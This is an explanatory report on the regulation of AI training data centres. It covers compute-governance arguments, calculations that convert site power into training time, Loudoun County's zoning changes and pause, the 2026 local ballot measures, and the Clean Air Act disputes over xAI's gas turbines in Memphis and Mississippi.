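# Regulation of AI training hardware: siting rules, grid rules and the missing safety oversight of compute

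## What a training site is and what a regulator could measure

AI training hardware is the equipment companies use to build AI models: specialised chips, the servers that hold them, the networks that join the servers, and the buildings and power supplies that keep them running. Governments regulate sites full of this hardware much as they regulate other large industrial plants, by looking at land use, pollution and the load on the electricity grid. Officials do not normally ask which models the owner or its customers will train, or how dangerous those models might be. Laws on advanced AI models instead place duties on the developer, the company that trains the model, and mostly do not regulate the building.

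A few rules fall between the two. US export controls cover the chips for national security reasons, and lawmakers have proposed, adopted and in some cases repealed measures that would make training hardware part of AI safety policy. Researchers call this approach compute governance. "Compute" can mean the computing work used to make a model or the hardware capacity to do that work. These quantities are measured in different units, as the arithmetic below shows.

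### From chip to power supply

The basic unit of a training site is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers build the chips into servers, also called nodes. A standard server for the H100, a widely used chip from the US company NVIDIA, holds eight GPUs, memory, networking equipment and two ordinary processors that coordinate the GPUs.

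Thousands of servers on a fast network form a cluster, which can work on one model as if it were a single machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a cluster of 24,000 H100s in one data-centre building. Meta used up to 16,000 of them at a time to train the largest Llama 3 model.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs enough cooling equipment to remove it. It also needs a substation and, in most cases, backup diesel generators. Engineers measure the building's electricity overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity use of the whole facility divided by that of the computing equipment. A site can have several such buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, counts buildings as one data centre if they are within roughly 10 km of each other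 and share a hardware owner or an operator.

Developers use this hardware for training and inference. In training, they feed data through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust its internal numbers (the weights) and repeat. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, a training run is a single job that can run continuously for months, during which servers average 70 to 80 percent of their rated power, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). Inference means running the finished model to answer queries, and it consists of many small jobs that arrive whenever users send them.

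Training and inference sites differ in how they load the grid and where they are built. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that these sites cause, compares training to a large and fairly steady industrial load when viewed hour by hour. The load is much less steady from second to second, because when many chips fall idle together, a site's power can drop from near full to 20 or 25 percent and recover just as quickly. Operators often put inference sites in or near cities so that answers reach users quickly, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) points out that the limited power supply there keeps such sites small. Training has no users waiting for answers, so a company can do it wherever it finds land and electricity.

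"Training site" describes a use, not a type of building. A company can train a model for three months and then use the same chips to serve customers. A regulator who cares about training therefore has to find out what equipment is there and what the owner is doing with it.

### The approvals a US project needs

The county or city government first decides whether zoning allows a data centre on the chosen land, and it usually issues the building permits too. State or local agencies issue most environmental permits, applying both federal law and their own. The air permit tends to matter most, since diesel generators and gas turbines pollute when they run, but a project may also need water permits. The builder applies to the electric utility for a grid connection, and the utility studies, often with the regional grid operator, whether the lines and power plants can handle the new load. State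 utility commissions set the terms, as do federal regulators for parts of the high-voltage network. The resulting files contain a lot of engineering detail. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates a site's size, mentions blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the owner's name, and the number and capacity of the generators.

### Why some researchers want to govern compute

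*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI development through hardware. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes. The paper starts from the observation that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models. Developers have acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. The paper then argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because of four properties.

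Large clusters are detectable. The paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, needs more than 25 megawatts (MW) before counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

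Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas no one has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of those chips. The paper also puts NVIDIA's share of the market for data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent, but that figure rests on sources from 2021 and 2023 and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

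Regulators could govern the use of models instead of their training, as most product law does, but Sastry and colleagues argue that use is too hard to find. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, copies spread easily, and someone who steals the weights can run them without a licence. Some harm could also occur at the developer before any release. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually in one place, which gives a regulator something large to look for before a dangerous model exists.

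The paper describes several limits and risks of regulating compute. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial facilities, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Small specialised models can be dangerous even when they use little compute. Reporting duties put commercial secrets and personal privacy at risk, and control over compute could concentrate power in a few hands. Its authors disagree about which of the proposed measures would be desirable.

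Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run on it. For that, the owner would have to monitor its computers, report how they are used, and separate AI work from everything else that most data centres do. AI chips alone do not show that a site is used for training, since most AI compute goes to inference. An estimate from Amazon's cloud business, already several years old, put inference's share at 90 percent.

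Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's general error rate will fall as compute grows, but particular abilities can appear without warning. A regulator may be able to use a chip count to decide where to look, but cannot use it to determine a model's safety profile, which is what tests show about the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it stays within its instructions.

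### From megawatts to training compute

Planning files and grid applications state a site's power in megawatts, and power limits how much computing the site can do. The conversion takes two steps. The number of chips is the site's power divided by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

$$N = \frac{P}{p}$$

The time for a training run is the total work $C$, in FLOP, divided by the useful speed of the whole cluster:

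$$T = \frac{C}{N \times F \times u}$$

Here $F$ is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and $u$ is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the cluster achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips, so $u$ is well below 1.

A 100 MW site can power about 71,000 H100 chips at 1.4 kW each. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation, they do about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which lawmakers have used as a compute threshold (the amount above which a legal duty applies), takes about 40 days.

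The example's 1.4 kW per chip is close to published figures for computing equipment, but it leaves out cooling. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the manufacturer's rating of an eight-GPU H100 server as 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to 1.45 kW. Its default for peak PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so with cooling included, each chip takes up 1.7 to 2.0 kW of the site's total supply. If the 100 MW in a grid application covers the whole site, it supports only 49,000 to 57,000 H100s, and the run takes 50 to 59 days.

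Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76 percent of the server's rated power. A regulator relying on electricity meters could therefore underestimate how heavily a site is being used, since a site drawing three quarters of its power capacity may already be running at full load.

The speed and utilisation figures match Meta's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which Meta puts at 38 to 43 percent of the peak. Those values are for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, at which an H100's theoretical peak speed is about twice as high.

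Using a chip from 2026 changes the result much more. NVIDIA says a 100 MW site holds 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, but does not say whether the 100 MW includes cooling. Each Rubin needs more power than an H100, so the site holds fewer chips, but each is several times faster.

| Chip and number format | Chips in 100 MW | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Days for $10^{26}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
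| H100, 16-bit, cooling included | 49,000–57,000 | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | 50–59 |
| H100, 16-bit, cooling left out | 71,000 | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | 40 |
| H100, 8-bit, cooling left out | 71,000 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 40,000 | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 18 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 40,000 | $17.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 4 |

The 8-bit rows are probably optimistic, because 40 percent utilisation is a 16-bit result and faster arithmetic leaves chips waiting for data more often. Even so, the same training run could take anywhere from four days to two months on 100 MW. A regulator can infer rather little from megawatts alone, but a good deal if it also knows the chip model and the number format.

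The table also shows that a power limit written into law becomes weaker as chips improve. Together, the two formulas show that the time for a run depends on the site's power and on $F/p$, the chip's speed per watt, and the law controls only the power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the speed per watt of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. Suppose a law sets the limit at 100 MW because a site of that size needs 40 days for $10^{26}$ FLOP. Two years later, a 50 MW site with new chips can do the same work in the same time, and after four years a 25 MW site can. Lawmakers would have to halve the limit every two years to keep it at the power needed for the same 40-day run. A threshold in FLOP avoids this problem, but it also becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer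 operations.

### Reading a site from outside

Researchers already do a version of this calculation without any legal powers, so a regulator that could demand documents should be able to do better. Epoch AI buys satellite images, identifies the cooling units on and around a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the electrical power of the computing equipment. It then infers the likely chips from the owner's known purchases and estimates their speed in FLOP/s. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the value in a permit document. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent.

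In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the developer formerly called xAI), had about 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW, slightly more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. With H100s, 1,000 MW of computing equipment could finish the $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about four days if the owner gave the whole site to it. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin may reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, far faster than chips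 gain in efficiency. Most of that growth must therefore come from larger sites, which require more land to be zoned and more power to be connected.

Satellite images and permits show much less about who uses a site. Developers rent capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret. The company named on the permit can also be different from the one using the site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site, and its competitor Anthropic as the user.

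A regulator who knew the user, the chips and the length of every run would still not know how the resulting models behave. Two runs of equal size on identical clusters can produce one model that reliably refuses to help with a cyberattack and another that does not, and only tests on the models can distinguish them. Local governments, environmental agencies and utilities approve the site, while the developer holds the test results. Which authority, if any, connects the site to the safety of the models that developers train there?

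## Zoning in Loudoun County, Virginia

A data centre first needs permission from local government to use the land. Loudoun County, in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the world. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports that the county has more than 250 data centres, which make up 38 percent of its tax base. The county estimates that together they draw at least 3 gigawatts at any time, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). The county's zoning rules put all data centres in one category, whether they run AI models, store files or stream video.

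### The county's power over land

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state legislature grants it and those that necessarily follow from the grant. Prince William County (2024), Loudoun's neighbour, covered the rule in a review of the laws that shape its data-centre policy. The state's zoning statute lets a county divide its land into districts and regulate land use in each one, including the size, height and position of buildings. It also requires the county to consider matters such as the character of the area, transport, public services, natural resources, farmland and property values.

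Loudoun's elected Board of Supervisors governs land use through two documents. The comprehensive plan sets long-term policy for the county's land. The zoning ordinance is binding law that determines which uses an owner may start by right in each district and which need a special exception.

### By-right approval before March 2025

For about 25 years Loudoun gave data centres practically the same status as offices, so companies could build them wherever the rules allowed offices, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*, a Russian trade report that relays Datacenter Dynamics. The builder filed a site plan, a set of engineering drawings showing the buildings, roads, drainage and landscaping. County staff had to approve the plan if it met every written standard in the ordinance, without a public hearing or a vote by the supervisors.

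Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024) required applicants to submit whatever information staff needed to check compliance with the data-centre standards, the first of which concerns the appearance of the façade. The county's *Use-Specific Standards* states that such rules are meant to limit harm to neighbouring properties, carry out state and federal law, and keep development orderly. A plan that met the standards was approved regardless of who the tenant would be. If staff rejected a plan, they had to identify the rule it broke, and the applicant could ask a court to check whether the refusal was actually based on the ordinance.

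### The special exception since March 2025

The supervisors voted 7 to 2 on 18 March 2025 to end this route for most new projects, according to *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* (Janney, 2025). Under the changes described in *Phase 1*, the county's project description, the comprehensive plan now treats data centres as a conditional use, and the zoning ordinance requires a special exception for them in the industrial park, general industry and heavy industry districts.

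The public, the county's planning staff, the Planning Commission and the Board of Supervisors now examine every application, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The applicant files drawings of the site and studies of the project's effects with the staff, who review them and send back comments. The commission, a body of appointed residents, then holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The Board holds another hearing and decides. A successful applicant must then file a site plan.

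The Planning Commission's advice does not bind the Board. Northcott reports in *Supervisors vote to move forward with data center zoning changes* that the commission recommended against the new rules in December 2024. The supervisors adopted them three months later.

At the hearings, officials consider whether the project fits the comprehensive plan and neighbouring uses, its noise, light and environmental effects, and whether roads and utilities can serve it. The Board can attach conditions, such as noise limits or extra planting along the boundary. State law allows "suitable regulations and safeguards", and Virginia's courts expect a condition to address a problem that the project creates. In a rezoning, which changes the rules for a piece of land, the applicant volunteers the conditions, known as proffers.

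The Board exempted some older projects from the change. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* gives the cut-off as 12 February 2025, and Holland & Knight add that projects within 500 feet of residential areas did not qualify. FOX 5 DC counted 23 exempt data centres that were still unbuilt, and two supervisors tried in 2026 to bring them under the new procedure. According to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders table debate over data center approvals*, the county attorney warned that this could cost $60 million in litigation, and the Board postponed the matter.

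### How a court reviews a refusal

An applicant has 30 days to challenge the Board's refusal in the county's circuit court. Virginia's judges presume that a board's zoning decision is reasonable. The applicant has to produce evidence that the refusal was unreasonable, and the county must then produce enough evidence to make the question "fairly debatable", meaning that reasonable people could disagree about it. If it does, the refusal stands. The Board therefore has much more freedom under the special exception than staff had when they checked a site plan.

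Two lawsuits from autumn 2026 will test that freedom. FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* describes both, mostly from the companies' court filings, so the county's side is missing.

A company called Quantum Park wanted to build two data centres on a technology campus where zoning approvals from 1998 already allowed them. It asked only to move the lines marking where buildings may stand, so that it could build over two stormwater ponds. Such a change to an approved plan also requires a Board vote. County staff found "no outstanding issues" and recommended approval, and the Planning Commission voted 7–1–1 in favour after a hearing and three work sessions. The Board refused the request in October. Quantum Park wants at least $184 million in damages and points out that in March 2025 the Board approved a data centre across the street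 under the same 1998 approvals.

The second company, OX LLC, already had the right to build data centres on its land but needed permission for a substation to power them. The Board refused the substation on 15 September. OX argues that the supervisors relied on considerations outside the ordinance, including grid policy, and knew that the data centres could not operate without the substation. The case shows that the county can block even a by-right data centre if it refuses the power supply. If a court finds that supervisors may not consider even grid policy, a refusal based on the AI models at a site would be hard to defend.

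### What officials examine

None of the subjects in the Quantum Park and OX disputes concerns computing. Neither do the priorities in *15 Best Practices for Communities Considering Data Centers* (2026), a handout from ACCG, Georgia's association of county governments. The handout, which refers readers to a paper by Loudoun's vice chair, Mike Turner, ranks six issues in descending order: sound, setback (the distance from the property line), sight, power, water and emissions. It also advises counties never to allow data centres by right.

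Stafford County, also in Virginia, offers a fuller record of one debate. On 19 November 2026 its planning commission considered 11 related applications for about 9 million square feet of data centres on 1,400 acres, and recommended refusal by 4 votes to 3. Potomac Local's *Stafford Planning Commission recommends denial of 11 data center applications* (2026) describes these subjects:

| Subject | What came up |
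|---|---|
| Land use | Fit with the comprehensive plan's rural character; location mostly outside the area for urban services |
| Forest and farmland | Loss of old-growth forest and agricultural land; tree preservation |
| Water | Reclaimed water for cooling; neighbours' wells; water and sewer extensions; stormwater and streams |
| Noise | Generator noise estimated from manufacturers' data, without field tests; construction hours |
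| Screening | Earth banks around the site |
| Roads | Effects on narrow rural roads |
| Money | Tax revenue of about $193 million at full build-out |
| Later years | Environmental monitoring by two universities; no duty to decommission the buildings |
| Tenant, chips or workload | Nothing |

The news report of the meeting names only one company, the land developer Peterson Companies, and nobody in it asks who would use 9 million square feet of computing space or for what. It also doesn't mention building height, although zoning law plainly covers it. The meeting ran past midnight, so the report may leave things out.

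Loudoun is now writing more detailed standards. According to Holland & Knight, this second phase covers data centres, substations, generators and microgrids (small local power networks), and deals with land use, compatibility and appearance.

Sometimes officials know the tenant but have promised not to reveal it. Developers often ask local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements before sharing their plans with them, and projects may go through the early stages under a code name. Companies want to keep competitors from learning their plans and landowners from raising prices. However, residents may not learn of a project until shortly before the hearing. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from getting figures on Google's water use, and released them only after a settlement in late 2022. A non-disclosure agreement would also hide which AI developer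 will use the site, which safety regulators need to know.

### The pause of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Loudoun's supervisors voted to pause decisions on many new data centres and substations while staff finish the standards. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) gives the length as 12 months, while FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* gives it as 10. The figures are consistent because, according to ServerNews, the Board backdated the 12-month pause to 15 September, leaving about ten months to run.

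The pause could affect 33 active applications. Ten are for data centres alone, ten combine data centres with substations, and the other 13 are for substations. Companies can still apply, and staff and the Planning Commission can keep working on applications, but the Board will generally postpone its hearings and votes. According to Business News This Week, the pause does not cover projects that staff can approve administratively or land in the Route 28 Tax District, and the Board may make exceptions for grid reliability. The county expects to finish its review in summer 2027.

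The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned the supervisors that developers might sue and reminded them that data centres bring the county about $1.3 billion a year in tax revenue. Because Loudoun has this revenue at stake, its change of course is more striking than a ban in a town with no data centres.

### Permits, caps and bans elsewhere

Most US states have a version of the special exception, often called a conditional-use permit. Other Virginia counties have moved towards Loudoun's position at different speeds. Fairfax County adopted standards in 2024 that still allow some data centres by right, but builders must submit one noise study before site-plan approval and another after construction. A building less than a mile from a Metro station entrance needs a special exception. Prince William's supervisors unanimously rejected plans for a nearly 2,000-acre development in July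 2026, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September they ended by-right approval altogether, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

Some places have adopted a ban or a cap instead of reviewing projects case by case. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres with 88 percent of the vote. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* notes that only another public vote can lift it. Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt to permits for data centres of 20 MW or more, but the governor vetoed it. At least 21 Maine municipalities have adopted similar limits, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*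 (2026).

Many of the caps are set at 25 MW of peak demand. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that thresholds of 20 to 25 MW roughly match the public's idea of a normal data centre, while critics say that they are hard to measure and rest on outdated figures for the average site. A cap this low keeps out the largest training sites but limits training poorly. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips and the assumptions of the previous section, a 25 MW site could complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about 72 days at 16-bit precision. The cap also blocks large sites that would only store files.

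### Counting the votes of 3 November 2026

Local ballot measures on data centres peaked at the midterm elections, and news reports gave very different totals. The best count is by Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of US elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted 41 measures, 40 of which went against data centres. Of those 40, voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have favoured them.

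| Approved measures against data centres | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoria | 3 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |

Only 25 of the 27 have legal force. The 13 defeated measures included seven non-binding questions and four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The only result in the industry's favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review step for large developments.

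The figure of 33 comes from an unfinished count. Early the next morning, when six more measures were heading for the same result, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* took it from a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44 restrictions. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts a "no" to a pro-industry question as a vote to restrict, so the 44 includes both new rules and defeated proposals, as does Ballotpedia's 40. The difference between 44 and 40 probably comes from Maine, where Common Dreams, using Redbud's list, named eight towns and Ballotpedia counted four measures. Four more would bring Ballotpedia's total from 41 to 45, with 44 against data centres and Harwood as the exception.

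Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in Piqua banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Most projects that already have permits will go ahead, because state law often protects existing approvals.

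### What voters objected to

WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found that people in Ohio worried most about their electricity bills, but also mentioned noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Black-led campaign groups argue companies put polluting sites in Black communities without giving residents a real say. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she objects to tax incentives and the public's limited part in decisions, not to artificial intelligence in general.

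Election results alone would exaggerate the opposition, because most measures began as petitions in places where people had already organised. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 31 citizen petitions among the 38 measures known in September. Polls of wider populations still find majority opposition. In a Pew survey, six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area. Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of adults in the state opposed construction in their communities and 57 percent supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

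An election-day poll comes closest to addressing AI itself. In it, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result does not distinguish fear of advanced models from anger about power bills. HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* reports that the issue ranked last of the five in the survey, behind concerns such as corruption and the cost of living.

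## Air permits for xAI's training site in Memphis

Zoning determines what a company may build on its land, but a company that burns gas there to make electricity also needs a permit to pollute the air. The best-known dispute over these permits concerns Colossus, the training site that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI ran gas turbines there for about a year without an air permit, then installed more, also without one, just across the state line in Mississippi.

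### Turbines before permits

xAI chose an empty Electrolux factory in March 2024 and had its first cluster working in July, after 122 days of construction. This chronology comes from *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online guide to the permits and court papers. The local utility could supply 50 MW at first. With cooling, the 100,000 GPUs of the first cluster needed something like 170 to 200 MW, and xAI made up the difference with gas turbines.

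In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center and three local groups complained to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis. Their *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) counted nearly 20 turbines totaling about 100 MW. It estimated that the turbines could emit about 130 US tons (120 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. NOx helps form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

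The department held that temporary turbines needed no permit, The Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. xAI applied for a permit that winter. By then it had run as many as 35 turbines, none with pollution controls for NOx, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025).

The department later explained its reasoning in a letter that classed temporary turbines of any size as "nonroad engines". These are portable machines that federal law regulates through their manufacturers instead of through permits for each site. However, the federal definition excludes any engine subject to the emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines with a heat input above 10 million British thermal units an hour, even if they sit on a trailer. The smallest turbines at Colossus had a heat input of about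 60 million units an hour. The objectors therefore had a much stronger argument than the department, based on the text of the rules.

### What a construction permit examines

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a significant stationary source of pollution. State and local agencies apply rules approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The applicant lists its equipment and calculates its potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant the equipment could release if it ran continuously for a year within its legal limits. The agency compares that amount with a threshold, which the objectors in Memphis put at 250 tons a year for this kind of plant.

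A plant above the threshold is a major source. Its owner has to install the best available control technology and model how the pollution will spread, to show that the surrounding air will still meet federal standards. Plants below the threshold get a lighter review, which gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026) describes a Texas permit that allows the developer VoltaGrid to emit 49.97 tons of NOx a year in an area where the threshold is 50.

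The agency examines the machines, their fuel and their exhaust, but not what the electricity is for. Michelle Taylor, the county's health director, said a permit shows only that an application meets "the legal requirement to pollute the environment", not that the project is healthy or in the public interest (Dries, *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*).

### The Shelby County permit

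The department issued the permit on 2 July 2025 to CTC Property, an xAI affiliate. It covers 15 turbines of about 16.5 MW each, roughly 247 MW in total. *xAI Colossus Memphis* gives the turbines' potential NOx emissions as 87.14 tons (79 tonnes) a year, which makes the plant a minor source. The permit limits NOx over each rolling 12-month period, and xAI records its emissions monthly.

xAI had until 1 September 2025 to install the controls, and the permit expires on 2 January 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The controls are selective catalytic reduction systems, which add ammonia to the exhaust and pass it over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, said that they hold NOx to 2 parts per million (ppm), 92 percent below the federal limit.

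| Site and status | Turbines | Capacity | NOx per year (US tons) | Origin of the emissions figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, before the permit, at the peak | 35 | over 420 MW | 1,000–2,100 | Objectors' estimate |
| Memphis, under the permit | 15 | about 247 MW | 87 | Permit file |
| Southaven, without permits, April 2026 | at least 27 | at least 495 MW | about 1,700 | NAACP's complaint |

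The permitted turbines are allowed to emit between a seventh and a fourteenth as much per megawatt as the objectors estimated for the earlier ones. Air permitting therefore greatly reduces pollution when an agency applies it.

The NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit two weeks later. They argued that at least 11 turbines not covered by the permit were still on the site and could emit at least 560 tons of NOx a year. By their count, Colossus was already a major source, so the new turbines should have gone through the stricter review. The permit also lacks hourly NOx limits and continuous exhaust monitoring, both of which the department had included in a draft permit for similar turbines at a nearby public power plant.

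The county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal in December 2025. It accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone and treated the dispute as moot, so it never decided whether they had needed a permit.

### What the air measurements show

The objectors calculated the emissions figures for the unpermitted turbines by counting turbines on aerial and satellite images, identifying the models and working out each one's potential annual emissions. The range of 1,000 to 2,100 tons reflects uncertainty about how much each turbine could emit. Actual emissions would be lower if xAI ran the turbines only part of the time.

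In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center asked EPA to declare that the Memphis area violates the federal ozone standard, which would bring stricter rules for new sources of pollution. Its petition used certified readings from five monitoring stations. Regulators average each year's fourth-highest daily eight-hour reading over three years. By this measure, four of the five stations were above the limit, though all five had been below it three years earlier.

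xAI added a large NOx source to an area where these readings show the air was already getting worse. The turbines' share of the ozone can't be calculated from them, because traffic and other industry also emit NOx, and the three-year averages include a long period before Colossus existed.

In response to objectors, the Health Department said that xAI had met all applicable federal, state and local rules, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI said in a statement published by WREG that the new emissions controls would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". That claim applies to the 15 permitted turbines, not to the previous year's emissions.

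### Across the state line

In March 2025 xAI bought property for a second data centre, Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven area of Memphis. Its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different state agency issues the permits. In July 2025 that agency wrote that it understood the plant's turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December.

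Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. The NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* puts their capacity at about 1,200 MW. xAI stated in its application that the turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

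But the permanent plant was not ready, and xAI kept adding temporary turbines. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gives the number as 69. The state originally allowed the temporary turbines to run for 12 months, and gave some of them another five months when the permanent ones were late. The state maintains that the temporary turbines comply with its rules.

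The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private parties bring "citizen suits" against polluters (NAACP, 2026). It claims that the companies needed construction permits and the best available controls, and that they broke a separate standard for hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits for them. The NAACP now estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year.

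The US Justice Department joined the case in June and asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss it. It called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and argued that the federal government alone could end citizen suits of this kind. Brown rejected that argument on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gives the government that power.

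On 30 October Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The ruling takes away xAI's main defence, but Brown has not yet found that the company broke the law. The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could halt the turbines during the case, is still pending. xAI said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, but that could take at least a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026).

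### The federal turbine rule

EPA (2026) addressed temporary turbines in a rule published on 15 January, which keeps turbines mounted on vehicles under the standards for stationary sources and does not treat them as nonroad engines. EPA explained that exempting them could leave them with no emission standards, because it has never written nonroad standards for turbines.

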